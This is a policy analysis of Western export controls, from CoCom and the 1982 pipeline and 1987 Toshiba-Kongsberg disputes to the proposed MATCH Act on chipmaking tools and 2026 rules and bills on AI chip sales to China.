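CoCom's list more than tripled before the Battle Act could have ended any country's aid, since the act's two waiting periods ran until late January 1952. American pressure may still have contributed, because the act replaced older provisions on aid and trade. But CoCom cut the list by more than a third in 1954, the year after the fighting in Korea stopped, even though American aid still exceeded the trade at stake.

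By the 1960s, American leverage varied from one ally to another. In November 1962 the United States used NATO to try to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. West Germany made its companies cancel contracts, while Britain, Italy and Japan went on selling. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipemaking.

Aid helps explain how CoCom began, but not why it lasted for decades after the aid had shrunk. In 1979, officials in West Germany, France and Japan said they would restrict military technology even without CoCom.

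### The Siberian pipeline dispute

In December 1981, after the military crackdown in Poland, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. Western European companies had already agreed to supply a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to their countries. In June 1982, Reagan extended the ban to equipment made by American companies' foreign subsidiaries or by foreign companies under American licenses (Reagan 1982, *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Annual Report on East-West Trade*).

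The Commerce Department based the new rule on section 6 of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which covered controls for foreign policy reasons. The rule was a precursor of today's foreign direct product rule. For example, a French company that paid royalties for American turbine technology could need US government permission to sell a turbine it had built in France, even if it had acquired that technology years earlier.

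The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R.* (1982) rejected the legal theory behind the rule. International law generally lets a state regulate people in its territory and its own nationals abroad, but the Communities argued that "goods and technology do not have any nationality". They added that the United States could not rely on the protective principle, because it had not based the rule on section 5 of the act, which covered national security.

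The Communities also pointed out that section 6 required the president to consider other countries' reactions and to try negotiating before imposing controls. These duties did not prevent the June rule, and ECRA's duty to seek allied cooperation is no stronger.

Britain responded under its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets the government forbid British companies to obey certain foreign measures. The *Protection of Trading Interests (US Reexport Control) Order 1982* (1982) applied that power to the American rules from 1 July. On 2 August, the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, ordered four companies with existing contracts not to comply. He limited the action because he had "no wish to escalate this dispute", according to Hansard (1982), the record of Parliament. Britain later raised the number to seven (Hansard, 1986).

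In the Dutch case, according to the legal education site Quimbee, a French company ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, from Sensor Nederland for delivery to the Soviet Union. Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, refused to deliver because of the American embargo. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), a court in The Hague found that neither the company's American ownership, nor American security, nor effects inside the United States justified the embargo. On 17 September, it ordered Sensor to deliver.

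Companies now risked punishment in the United States if they delivered and at home if they did not. Washington began to retreat in September, narrowing its penalties as a Soviet ship in Scotland loaded equipment from John Brown Engineering, one of the four British companies, according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, saying in an address that they were no longer needed because the allies had agreed to stronger measures (Reagan Library, 1982).

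The claim that the sanctions had produced that agreement was immediately disputed. President Mitterrand said France had no part in any accord, and senior French officials said there was none, according to NZPA-Reuter's *France remains apart from gasline accord*. Reagan wrote in the White House's *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982) that the allies would not approve new contracts for Soviet gas during an urgent study. This was a real concession if they kept to it, but it did not affect the existing pipeline contracts.

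The sanctions may have made the talks more urgent, but minutes from the Margaret Thatcher Foundation suggest that keeping the sanctions out of the discussion helped the talks succeed. Secretary of State Shultz told colleagues that the allies had carefully avoided the subject, and that their common ground on trade let them feel they were not negotiating under duress.

In November 1984, Britain and the United States agreed on consultation arrangements that gave them a way to handle individual cases, though they still disagreed about jurisdiction. From 1983 to early 1986, British officials raised with Washington about 20 cases involving American reexport controls.

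### Section 5(k) and countries outside CoCom

Sweden and Switzerland, which had never joined CoCom, could supply some of the goods on its lists. They cooperated informally but did not want formal ties that would compromise their neutrality. At a high-level meeting in 1982, CoCom members called for measures against reexports through such countries, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls*.

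Section 5(k) of the 1979 act directed the State Department to negotiate with countries outside CoCom. In 1985 Congress added an incentive for those countries to cooperate. If a country agreed to restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's, the Commerce Department had to license American exports to it as it did exports to CoCom members. The United States later gave this treatment to several countries, including Switzerland and Finland. Swiss companies could then buy American computers with less delay, without Switzerland having to join CoCom.

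Like BIS's 2024 license exception, section 5(k) offered easier access to American goods, but it required Commerce to provide that access once the agreement was in place. Section 5(k) is therefore the closest precedent for a law that entitles partners to favorable treatment.

It is hard to know how much the reward in section 5(k) changed countries' behavior, because they had other reasons to cooperate, including access to Western technology and a wish to avoid a serious confrontation with CoCom members. The National Academies' *Elements of a New Response* reports that Ireland, a non-member, ran controls similar to CoCom's. Still, section 5(k) never set off anything like the pipeline dispute, because a government that disliked the terms could decline them and keep its existing position.

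### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the 1988 trade act

In 1981 a Soviet trading organization arranged to buy four huge milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. The machines could shape quieter submarine propellers, which would make the submarines harder for American forces to track. Kongsberg Trading, part of a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* puts the cost at $17.4 million and says the sellers told Japan's trade ministry that the machines were a model CoCom allowed and were for a civilian plant in Leningrad.

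The sale became public in 1987. Estimates of what the United States would have to spend to restore its advantage ranged from $8 billion to $30 billion. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos outside the Capitol, and on 30 June the Senate voted for sanctions.

The Reagan administration objected to mandatory sanctions. In papers circulated as the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), the State Department argued that they would discourage cooperation and invite retaliation. It also wanted to keep the standards for punishment vague, because exporters might use precise ones to work out what they could do without being punished.

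Japan had already begun to act. Police raided Toshiba Machine in April, and in May the government banned the company from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. On the day of the Senate vote, the trade ministry announced more licensing staff. In September, parliament raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and proposed extending its time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten, after the two-year limit had prevented most charges in the case.

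The prospect of American sanctions probably hastened the later Japanese reforms, but the sanctions themselves came too late to cause them. Reagan did not sign the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act until August 1988. By then a Japanese court had fined Toshiba Machine about $15,000, which renewed the anger in Congress. According to the order that CustomsMobile reproduces, federal agencies could not buy from the two subsidiaries or their parent companies, and imports from the subsidiaries were banned for three years.

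The same act set penalties for future cases, and those penalties remain in section 4611 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. The president must ban a foreign company's products from the American market and from government purchasing for two to five years if the company broke a national regulation that carried out the CoCom agreement and the violation substantially improved important Soviet bloc capabilities. The attorney general may also sue for the cost of restoring American military preparedness.

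Section 4611 also gives allied governments a reason to enforce their own rules. The president may not penalize a violator's parent or affiliates if they did not knowingly take part and their government had an effective control system. Such a system includes adequate penalties, technical experts to review licenses and trained investigators. ECRA left this section in place in 2018, but CoCom no longer exists, so Congress would have to rewrite it for a chip regime.

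### Agreed rules and American rules

Whether allied law allowed the sales mattered more than the size of the American penalties. In 1982 the United States used its pipeline rule to punish European companies for sales their governments had approved, and Britain ordered its companies to defy the rule. In 1988 it punished companies for sales that Japanese and Norwegian law had prohibited. Japan and Norway accepted that the Toshiba sale was wrong and tightened their laws. The MATCH Act's threat to extend American controls to allied companies is more like the pipeline rule, although it would first give allies time to act.

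Penalties for breaking agreed rules can still weaken a regime. Bown argues that the harsher the penalty, the less willing an ally will be to add products to the common list, because each addition creates new ways for its companies to break the rules. The Berlin Wall fell little more than a year after the 1988 act, so nobody learned whether the act would have had this effect. To reduce the danger, Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, suggests that the home country punish the company first, and that the United States step in only if that punishment is much weaker than an American one.

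Wrubel's approach would suit a chip regime, but the partners would have to agree in advance on what counts as a weak punishment. Toshiba Machine's $15,000 fine looks trivial for part of a company with $17 billion in annual revenue. But Wrubel expected the year-long trade ban to cost the firm millions of dollars, so Japan could have argued that it had punished the firm adequately.

### What has changed since CoCom

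CoCom's members shared an enemy in the Soviet Union. In 1979 their officials agreed on keeping weapons technology from it and argued mainly about dual-use goods. AI chips and chipmaking tools are dual-use, so CoCom's experience with weapons is weak evidence of how easily allies would agree to control them. During the Korean War, CoCom also tried stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union, but its members abandoned the stricter treatment in 1957.

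Trade with the adversary was also much smaller during the Cold War. The communist countries took a low and fairly stable share of Japan's trade in the 1970s, whereas China is now a major customer of the Japanese and Dutch toolmakers. The United States no longer pays for its allies' recovery, and it lacks the broad technological lead it had in 1949. Bown suggests that new government-subsidized chip factories in the United States, Europe and Japan could replace some of the toolmakers' lost sales. This would partly serve the purpose that aid once did, but companies would still have to give up existing Chinese customers.

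American dependence on allied companies also limits how severely Washington can punish them. In 1987, large American companies lobbied against banning Toshiba's products because they relied on its parts, and the 1988 act exempted spare parts and essential components. A ban on imports from ASML would be even harder to carry out, because advanced American chip factories depend on its machines.

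## The MATCH Act and its deadline for allies

The MATCH Act would give allied governments a fixed period to match American controls on chipmaking tools. If a government missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's companies. BIS already claims the power to do this, so the bill's main effect would be to require BIS to use it.

The bill is close to becoming law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defense package, and Eastland reports that this was the last approval the bill's supporters needed from congressional leaders. Both chambers must still pass the package, and its text was not public on 5 December.

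### The versions so far

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the House on 2 April, and Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in the Senate on 13 April. Later that month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In July, Ricketts and Senator Andy Kim filed another version, which appears in the Congressional Record, as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill.

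| Version | Officials list tools and factories by | Allies must match by | Possible extension | Servicing of restricted tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April | Day 60 | Day 150 | 90 days | License, with a policy of denial |
| Senate bill, 13 April | Day 60 | Day 150 | 90 days | License, with a policy of denial |
| House committee substitute, April | Day 90 | Day 240 | 60 days | License, with an unclear standard |
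| Senate defense amendment, 13 July | Day 60 | Day 150 | 90 days, or a 30-day deferral for an ally about to match | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Final defense bill | Text not public | Text not public | Text not public | License, according to Eastland |

If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and the 240-day deadline on 17 August. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives the period as eight months, which could be either the House deadline or the Senate's 150 days with the full extension.

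Past experience suggests 150 days is too short. Japan and the Netherlands each took about six months or longer to put their 2023 controls into force, even though both had already agreed to act. Under the Senate timetable, allies might also wait 60 days for the American list, leaving them 90 days to match it.

### Choosing the tools and factories

BIS and the State Department would first identify the tools that no "country of concern" makes in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Countries of concern include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

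The Senate bill defines the test more precisely. Production counts as sufficient if it could meet 75% of current demand from the countries of concern. A Chinese tool counts as comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to buy it as the market leader's. For example, if a Chinese company could supply 80% of that demand for a type of etching tool, but chipmakers in Taiwan still preferred the American model, that type of tool would stay under control.

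The Senate bill applies this test as of the date of enactment, so a tool that China mastered in 2029 would remain restricted even though the restriction no longer achieved much. The House committee removed the fixed date, but its substitute has a minimum list that officials cannot shorten, including everything in two entries of the American control list, 3B001 and 3B002. Tom's Hardware reports that the committee dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures, and left deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines as the only tools under a countrywide ban. The substitute is broader than that, because 3B001 also covers many deposition and etching tools.

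Officials would also list the Chinese factories that may not receive even ordinary equipment. The substitute covers advanced chip factories in China, Chinese toolmakers, and restricted facilities of SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It exempts existing foreign-owned factories, which protects South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers with plants in China.

The April bills went much further. They covered any facility, inside or outside China, of a company that had a joint research agreement with Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker. Read literally, the bills could cut off a German chip factory from American-linked tools because its owner did joint research with Hua Hong. The House committee removed this clause. If the final text restored it, European governments would have a strong objection unrelated to ASML.

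An "allied supplier country" is any country outside the countries of concern that makes a key tool or component, which could include Germany. UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов раскритиковал MATCH Act США*, which summarises POLITICO's reporting, names the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf as ASML suppliers that the bill might affect.

### From negotiation to American jurisdiction

American diplomats would seek two kinds of controls from each ally. The first would require a license to send key tools anywhere in a country of concern. The second would cover all goods within potential American jurisdiction going to the listed factories, as well as the servicing of equipment there.

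The Netherlands could adopt the first much more easily than the second under its existing powers. The bills also accept other policies with "the same practical effect", such as a Dutch refusal to license spare parts for the listed factories. American officials would decide whether such a policy was enough.

The House and Senate versions differ on what happens if only some supplier countries match the American controls. Under the House substitute, BIS must require a license for servicing at any listed factory unless officials certify that all the supplier countries have matched them. If Japan matched the controls and the Netherlands did not, Tokyo Electron's engineers could need American permission because of a Dutch decision. Under the Senate versions, each country is judged separately, which gives Japan a better reason to act first.

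If a country has not matched American controls, BIS would extend them to that country's tools. It could do so directly, through the foreign direct product rule, or indirectly, by restricting what foreign toolmakers may do with essential American components. The indirect route could be very effective against ASML, which makes the light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego. BIS already has jurisdiction to attach conditions to exports from California.

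The substitute also requires BIS to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers to explain the new rules and the penalties for breaking them. A Dutch company would therefore receive instructions directly from an American agency while its own government was still objecting.

### How automatic the trigger is

In the Senate versions, the controls take effect only if the administration certifies that officials have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine American security. An administration that wanted to keep negotiating could decline to certify this. It would then be in breach of the bill's deadline, but nobody could easily enforce that deadline in court.

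Under the House substitute, the controls would apply unless officials certify that every ally has matched them. To use the extension, the Commerce Secretary would need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy secretaries, evidence that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps", and a report on measures to prevent stockpiling. The secretary could not use the extra time to accept allied controls weaker than the American ones.

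One clause in the substitute could undermine this firmness by stating that nothing in the act directs officials to adopt "unilateral controls" that allied controls do not match in practice. The clause seems intended to keep American toolmakers from bearing the burden alone, but an administration reluctant to confront the Netherlands could cite it as a reason not to act.

BIS would also have to enforce whatever it published. In 2025 it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule without rescinding it, so a statutory duty to issue a regulation does not guarantee enforcement. The duty would still make inaction more visible and politically riskier than it is now.

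### How the controls end and return

An ally that matched after the deadline would have no right to relief. Under the House bills and the April Senate bill, officials "may" end or modify the American controls once the ally has acted. If they find that the ally has since weakened its own controls, they "shall" restore the American ones within 60 days. The substitute counts lenient licensing as weakening, so an ally could not keep a strict list and approve every application.

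This imbalance is a serious weakness in a bill meant to encourage cooperation. Section 5(k) of the 1979 act required Commerce to ease licensing for countries once they had comparable controls. Under MATCH, an ally can count on a reward only if it acts before the deadline. Changing "may" to "shall" in the termination clause would fix this without weakening the controls.

Both House versions expire five years after enactment, while the April Senate bill has no expiry date. ChinaTalk's description of the bill as making controls on chipmaking tools almost immutable therefore fits the Senate bill much better. Under the House text, a president taking office in January 2029 would still face the duty for almost three years. After the duty expired, BIS could keep the same rules under ECRA or withdraw them.

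None of these texts would compensate allies for lost sales. The April Senate bill comes closest to acknowledging the problem. It describes an agreement with "positive incentives" as the most sustainable path, but only requires officials to brief Congress on what those incentives might be.

### The case for a deadline

The sponsors' main complaint is that American companies have given up business to allied companies. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) describes allied firms "backfilling" American tools and servicing equipment that American engineers are not allowed to. The sponsors see a deadline as leverage for diplomats, since an ally that matches US controls can license its own companies' exports.

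The amount of equipment involved gives the security argument some force. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that puts the DUV machines in Chinese factories at 340 or more, up from less than half that many when 2023 ended. SMIC uses such machines to make Huawei's AI processors. Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of these chips are usable, compared with a usual 80%. The low yield raises the cost of each working chip, but a government that badly wants the chips can cover the extra expense.

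A deadline would also address doubts that BIS will act. ChinaTalk notes that BIS has not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking tools since December 2024, apart from this autumn's separate measures on remote access. A Dutch or Japanese official could reasonably have concluded from this that it was safe to wait.

The reported change on servicing weakens the part of the bill that would have worked fastest. A ban on maintenance would gradually reduce what the existing 340 machines could produce, which a ban on new machines would not do. The House substitute requires a license for servicing but does not clearly impose a presumption of denial. BIS must still certify each year that it reviews servicing applications under "the same standard", which could bring the presumption back. If the final bill uses this wording, its effect on Chinese factories will depend heavily on how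 BIS decides individual applications.

The change could also leave American toolmakers at a disadvantage. If BIS licensed ASML's engineers to work in a Chinese factory but kept American engineers out, the complaint behind the bill would remain. To avoid this, BIS would have to apply the same standard to both.

### What the allies object to

Dutch ministers object first to Washington making the decision. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions go much too far. Prime Minister Rob Jetten calls the bill unwise and unnecessary, given existing rules and agreements. His cabinet wrote to Congress after a letter from the Dutch parliament, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*.

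The EU's trade chief, Sefcovic, argues that Europe's controls already work and that "there is no leakage", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the Chinese state outlet Global Times that cites Reuters and Bloomberg. This may be true if leakage means illegal sales. But the MATCH Act's sponsors mostly object to legal sales, so the two sides disagree about how much China should be able to buy, not how well Europe enforces its rules.

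Sjoerdsma's argument about consistency is better. *ASML Aktie* (2026), a German investor report, says he complained that the United States still allowed very advanced AI chips to go to China while trying to restrict its allies further. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since said it stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there. Another bill in the defense package would restrict chip sales by statute, and passing it with the MATCH Act would answer part of his complaint.

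China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, far more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue that people usually cite. The higher figure is best read as an upper limit, because the bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories and BIS could license some servicing. Japan has a similar problem, because Tokyo Electron earns an even larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, according to the Hindustan Times.

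ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, so Chinese buyers were already switching to local tools under looser controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, defended the bill by telling a Dutch newspaper that Beijing will eventually push ASML out of the market anyway.

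Dassen is probably right about the direction of the ban's effects. It would give Chinese lithography companies guaranteed customers, including factories that make simple chips for cars and appliances, and it would cut the revenue that funds ASML's research. But China has gained almost no ground in lithography so far, and the bill would deny it new machines immediately. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how many years a Chinese replacement would take and how much military or AI advantage the delay would provide. Neither side has a reliable estimate of either.

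A lithography specialist quoted under a pseudonym in the Hindustan Times warns that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, a Chinese company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and collect their data. A license requirement reduces this risk because BIS could allow enough servicing to keep ASML involved, though the servicing would also keep the factories productive.

The dispute has already affected diplomacy. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill. In a joint declaration, he and his Chinese counterpart reaffirmed their consultations on export controls. The Netherlands has not loosened any control in response, so this is only mild evidence of damage. But a joint regime on chipmaking tools would need the Dutch government to coordinate with Washington first.

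### A company under three sets of law

Suppose ASML has a $10 million contract to maintain machines at an SMIC factory, and BIS denies it a license. If ASML did the work anyway, it could face a civil penalty under ECRA of $20 million, twice the contract's value, and criminal charges if the violation was willful. BIS could also restrict ASML's access to American parts, which would harm the company far more than the fine.

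China could punish ASML for complying with the MATCH Act. In January 2021, its commerce ministry issued rules against foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. The ministry can forbid compliance with such a law, and a Chinese company that loses money because someone complied can sue for damages. These rules closely fit the MATCH Act, which would stop SMIC from buying from a Dutch company. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 also forbids helping to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies. IO+ reports that, under decrees adopted in 2026, foreign companies risk heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

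The EU's own law of this kind, the Blocking Statute of 1996, forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, mainly American sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran. Companies can sue for losses those laws cause, and European courts cannot enforce foreign judgments based on them. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's.

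The MATCH Act is not in the annex, so EU law does not currently forbid ASML from complying with it. The Commission could add it without new legislation, as long as neither the European Parliament nor the member states objected. When the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, the Commission updated the annex in about two months.

That episode also shows the statute's limits. The French energy company Total still left a major Iranian gas project, and many other large European companies withdrew from Iran, because they could not risk losing access to the American financial system. In a 2021 case about a German telecoms company that had cut off an Iranian bank, the EU's highest court held that judges could reverse such a decision but had to weigh the cost to the company, so the prohibition is not absolute.

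The statute would protect ASML even less than it protected Total. It could forbid ASML to follow an American rule but could not make anyone in San Diego ship a light source. ASML would probably ask the Commission for permission to comply with the rule. Adding the act to the annex might therefore be most useful as a protest or a way to make Washington negotiate individual cases, as it did with Britain after the pipeline dispute.

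The EU could instead use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which lets it respond with tariffs or limits on public contracts when a foreign government uses trade measures to force a policy choice on a member state. MATCH arguably qualifies, since it threatens American controls unless an ally adopts its own. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that all EU instruments remained available but that Paris would not react impulsively, according to the Global Times. Jetten would not say whether the Netherlands might use American chipmakers' dependence on ASML as leverage.

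### Whether a mandatory trigger helps a negotiator

Negotiators can sometimes gain by giving up their freedom to concede. If American officials could truthfully say that the law left them no choice, the Dutch would have less reason to wait for a better offer. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter commentary by Amuse on X, argues that the bill would instead weaken the president by limiting which offers he may accept. Jetten plans to discuss the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

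Both views are partly right. Suppose full alignment would cost Dutch companies $5 billion a year in Chinese sales. Today, the Netherlands can protect those sales by refusing to align. If the trigger worked, the companies would lose them whether or not the Netherlands aligned.

But refusing could still be the better choice politically. If the Netherlands adopted the controls itself, its ministers would have to defend them to Dutch voters and to Beijing, whereas they could blame Washington for controls it imposed. According to *ASML Aktie*, Sjoerdsma has said that he saw no sign of Chinese retaliation and that Beijing considers the bill an American matter. Beijing might be more likely to retaliate against a Dutch law with the same effect.

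In return for taking that responsibility, the Netherlands would keep the right to decide on licenses. That right would be worth less the more closely its decisions had to match American ones. A strict test of equivalence could therefore leave an ally with little reason to act before the deadline, even if it fully believed the threat.

The strict test could also rule out a useful compromise. The Netherlands might offer to stop all sales of immersion DUV machines to China and control most spare parts, but still allow repairs needed for safety. The president could accept that offer under ECRA, but under the House substitute officials would have to find that it had the same practical effect as the American rules. The softer treatment of servicing should make such a deal easier, because BIS could license the same repairs.

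Past cases don't settle the argument. The Netherlands blocked the 2019 EUV sale without a statutory deadline. In 2024 the Dutch took over licensing for two older ASML machines, which Amuse on X cites as proof that existing law is flexible enough. That case also supports the sponsors, because the American control came first. But BIS had limited that control to specific machines the Dutch were willing to list, while MATCH would cover many more products and services at once.

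If the act passes, the best evidence that the deadline worked would be a new Dutch or Japanese restriction on servicing before it expires. Both governments have resisted restricting servicing for years. They have added tools to their control lists fairly regularly without a deadline, so another addition would prove little. If they let the deadline pass and then challenged the American rules, that would suggest the deadline had hardened their position. Compromises lost because of the act would be harder to detect, since they would appear mainly in diplomatic records of offers that American officials wanted to accept but could not.

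## Bills that fix the terms of chip licenses

In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration used BIS's discretion under ECRA to allow some AI chip sales to China again and to suspend another control during trade talks. Two bills in the December 2026 defense package, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, would limit that discretion. Congress dropped an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, in 2025.

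### Case-by-case review for the H200

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a presumption of denial to exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP) and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Two existing products fall under both limits. Nvidia's H200 scores 15,832 and has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, and AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900 and has a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 scores 36,000, so it stayed under the presumption of denial.

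To qualify, a chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need for similar or better chips. The buyer must screen its remote users, and an American laboratory must test samples in the United States before export.

Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had delivered 600,000 H200s for US use, it could sell up to 300,000 to China. The cap limits China's share of one product, but it rises with American sales, so it does not fix how much computing power China can buy.

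The rule is stricter for Chinese companies operating abroad. A company in Shanghai can get case-by-case review, but its data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. BIS issued the rule in final form, effective on publication, with no prior comment period.

### The 25% payment

When President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, he wrote that 25% "will be paid to the United States of America", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The 15% arrangement for the H20 had already raised doubts about whether the government could charge for a license. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had not published a regulation implementing it.

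ECRA forbids fees "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a license application (50 U.S.C. § 4815). The government could argue that paying a share of sales revenue is a condition of an approved license rather than a fee for considering the application. The distinction is thin, because a company that refused to pay would not get the license.

The administration avoided the problem by collecting the H200 money as a tariff. On 14 January 2026, the day before BIS's rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security. The tariff applied to chips within performance ranges that include the H200 and the MI325X, and it exempted chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses.

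TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could ordinarily ship it directly to China. But BIS's rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and it requires the chips to be tested there too. Chips for China therefore enter the United States, incur the tariff and leave again. The testing helps BIS verify a chip's performance, but an American laboratory could have done it in Taiwan.

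The Constitution's Export Clause bans taxes on "Articles exported from any State". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbor charge on exports, set at 0.125% of the cargo's value. The government had called it a user fee, but the Court held that such a fee must fairly match the services the exporter uses, and that a cargo's value is a poor measure of them. On $1 billion of goods, the harbor charge was $1.25 million, while a 25% payment would be $250 million, far more than reviewing the licenses could cost.

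A tariff is formally a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. Courts have also upheld general taxes on goods that their owners later exported. An exporter could reply that this tariff exempts most chips that stay in the country, so it falls mainly on those that leave. That argument has force, but the companies best placed to make it need BIS's permission to sell. The Supreme Court's ruling against IEEPA tariffs did not affect this tariff, because it rests on a different statute.

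For allies, the signal the payment sends matters more than the legal questions it raises. The United States was asking Dutch and Japanese companies to give up sales to China for security reasons while it collected revenue from American companies' sales there.

### A control suspended in a trade truce

BIS's affiliates rule of 30 September 2025 covers companies that are at least half owned by Entity List firms, counting those firms' direct and indirect shares together, according to the Federal Register. If Huawei owned 30% of a chip designer and SMIC owned 20%, the rule would cover the designer even though neither company controlled it. The rule would stop a listed company from buying through a new subsidiary that BIS had not yet named.

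BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year from 10 November 2025, six weeks after it took effect. In return, China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes.

The affiliates rule was due to return on 10 November 2026. On 23 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China had extended their truce by two months, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). Exporters did not learn whether the extension covered the rule until six weeks later, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed on 5 November, confirmed that the rule would stay suspended until 10 January 2027. China extended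 its suspension of controls on 16 American entities for the same two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports. As of 5 December the rule was still suspended, and it will return in January unless the bureau acts again.

BIS expected the first year of suspension to save exporters only 245 license applications, but that figure excludes sales that companies would have given up without applying.

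The administration had a reasonable case for the trade, because chipmakers and arms manufacturers need rare earths and allied companies also benefit when China keeps exporting them. But an ally that had copied the affiliates rule in October 2025 would have had to decide by mid-November whether to enforce it alone. Neither of the chip bills in the defense package would prevent a repeat, because neither covers the ownership of listed companies.

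### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would work

The AI OVERWATCH Act would write license terms for AI chips into ECRA. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, and the Senate added its own version to the defense bill in July. Eastland reports that the version cleared for the final package changed little, but its text was not yet public on 5 December, so the provisions described below come from earlier versions.

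The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 27 June, sets two tiers of data-center chips. "Covered" chips need a license for China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and for companies based in those countries wherever they operate. These chips include those with a TPP of at least 4,800 and some lower-scoring chips with high performance density or fast memory. Nvidia's H20, for instance, has a TPP of only 2,368, but its memory moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second, above the bill's limit of 1,400.

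BIS would have to refuse every license for a "restricted" chip. Restricted chips include those that score at least 21,000, the same threshold as in the January rule. They also include weaker chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, if those score at least 4,800 or meet one of the density criteria. The second category would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip for China that scores just below 21,000.

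| Chip | TPP | BIS rule of January 2026 | House text of June 2026, after its temporary ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case review | License possible after notice to Congress |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | Case-by-case review | License possible after notice to Congress |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial | Banned |
| Hypothetical chip first sold in March 2026 | 5,000 | Presumption of denial | Banned |

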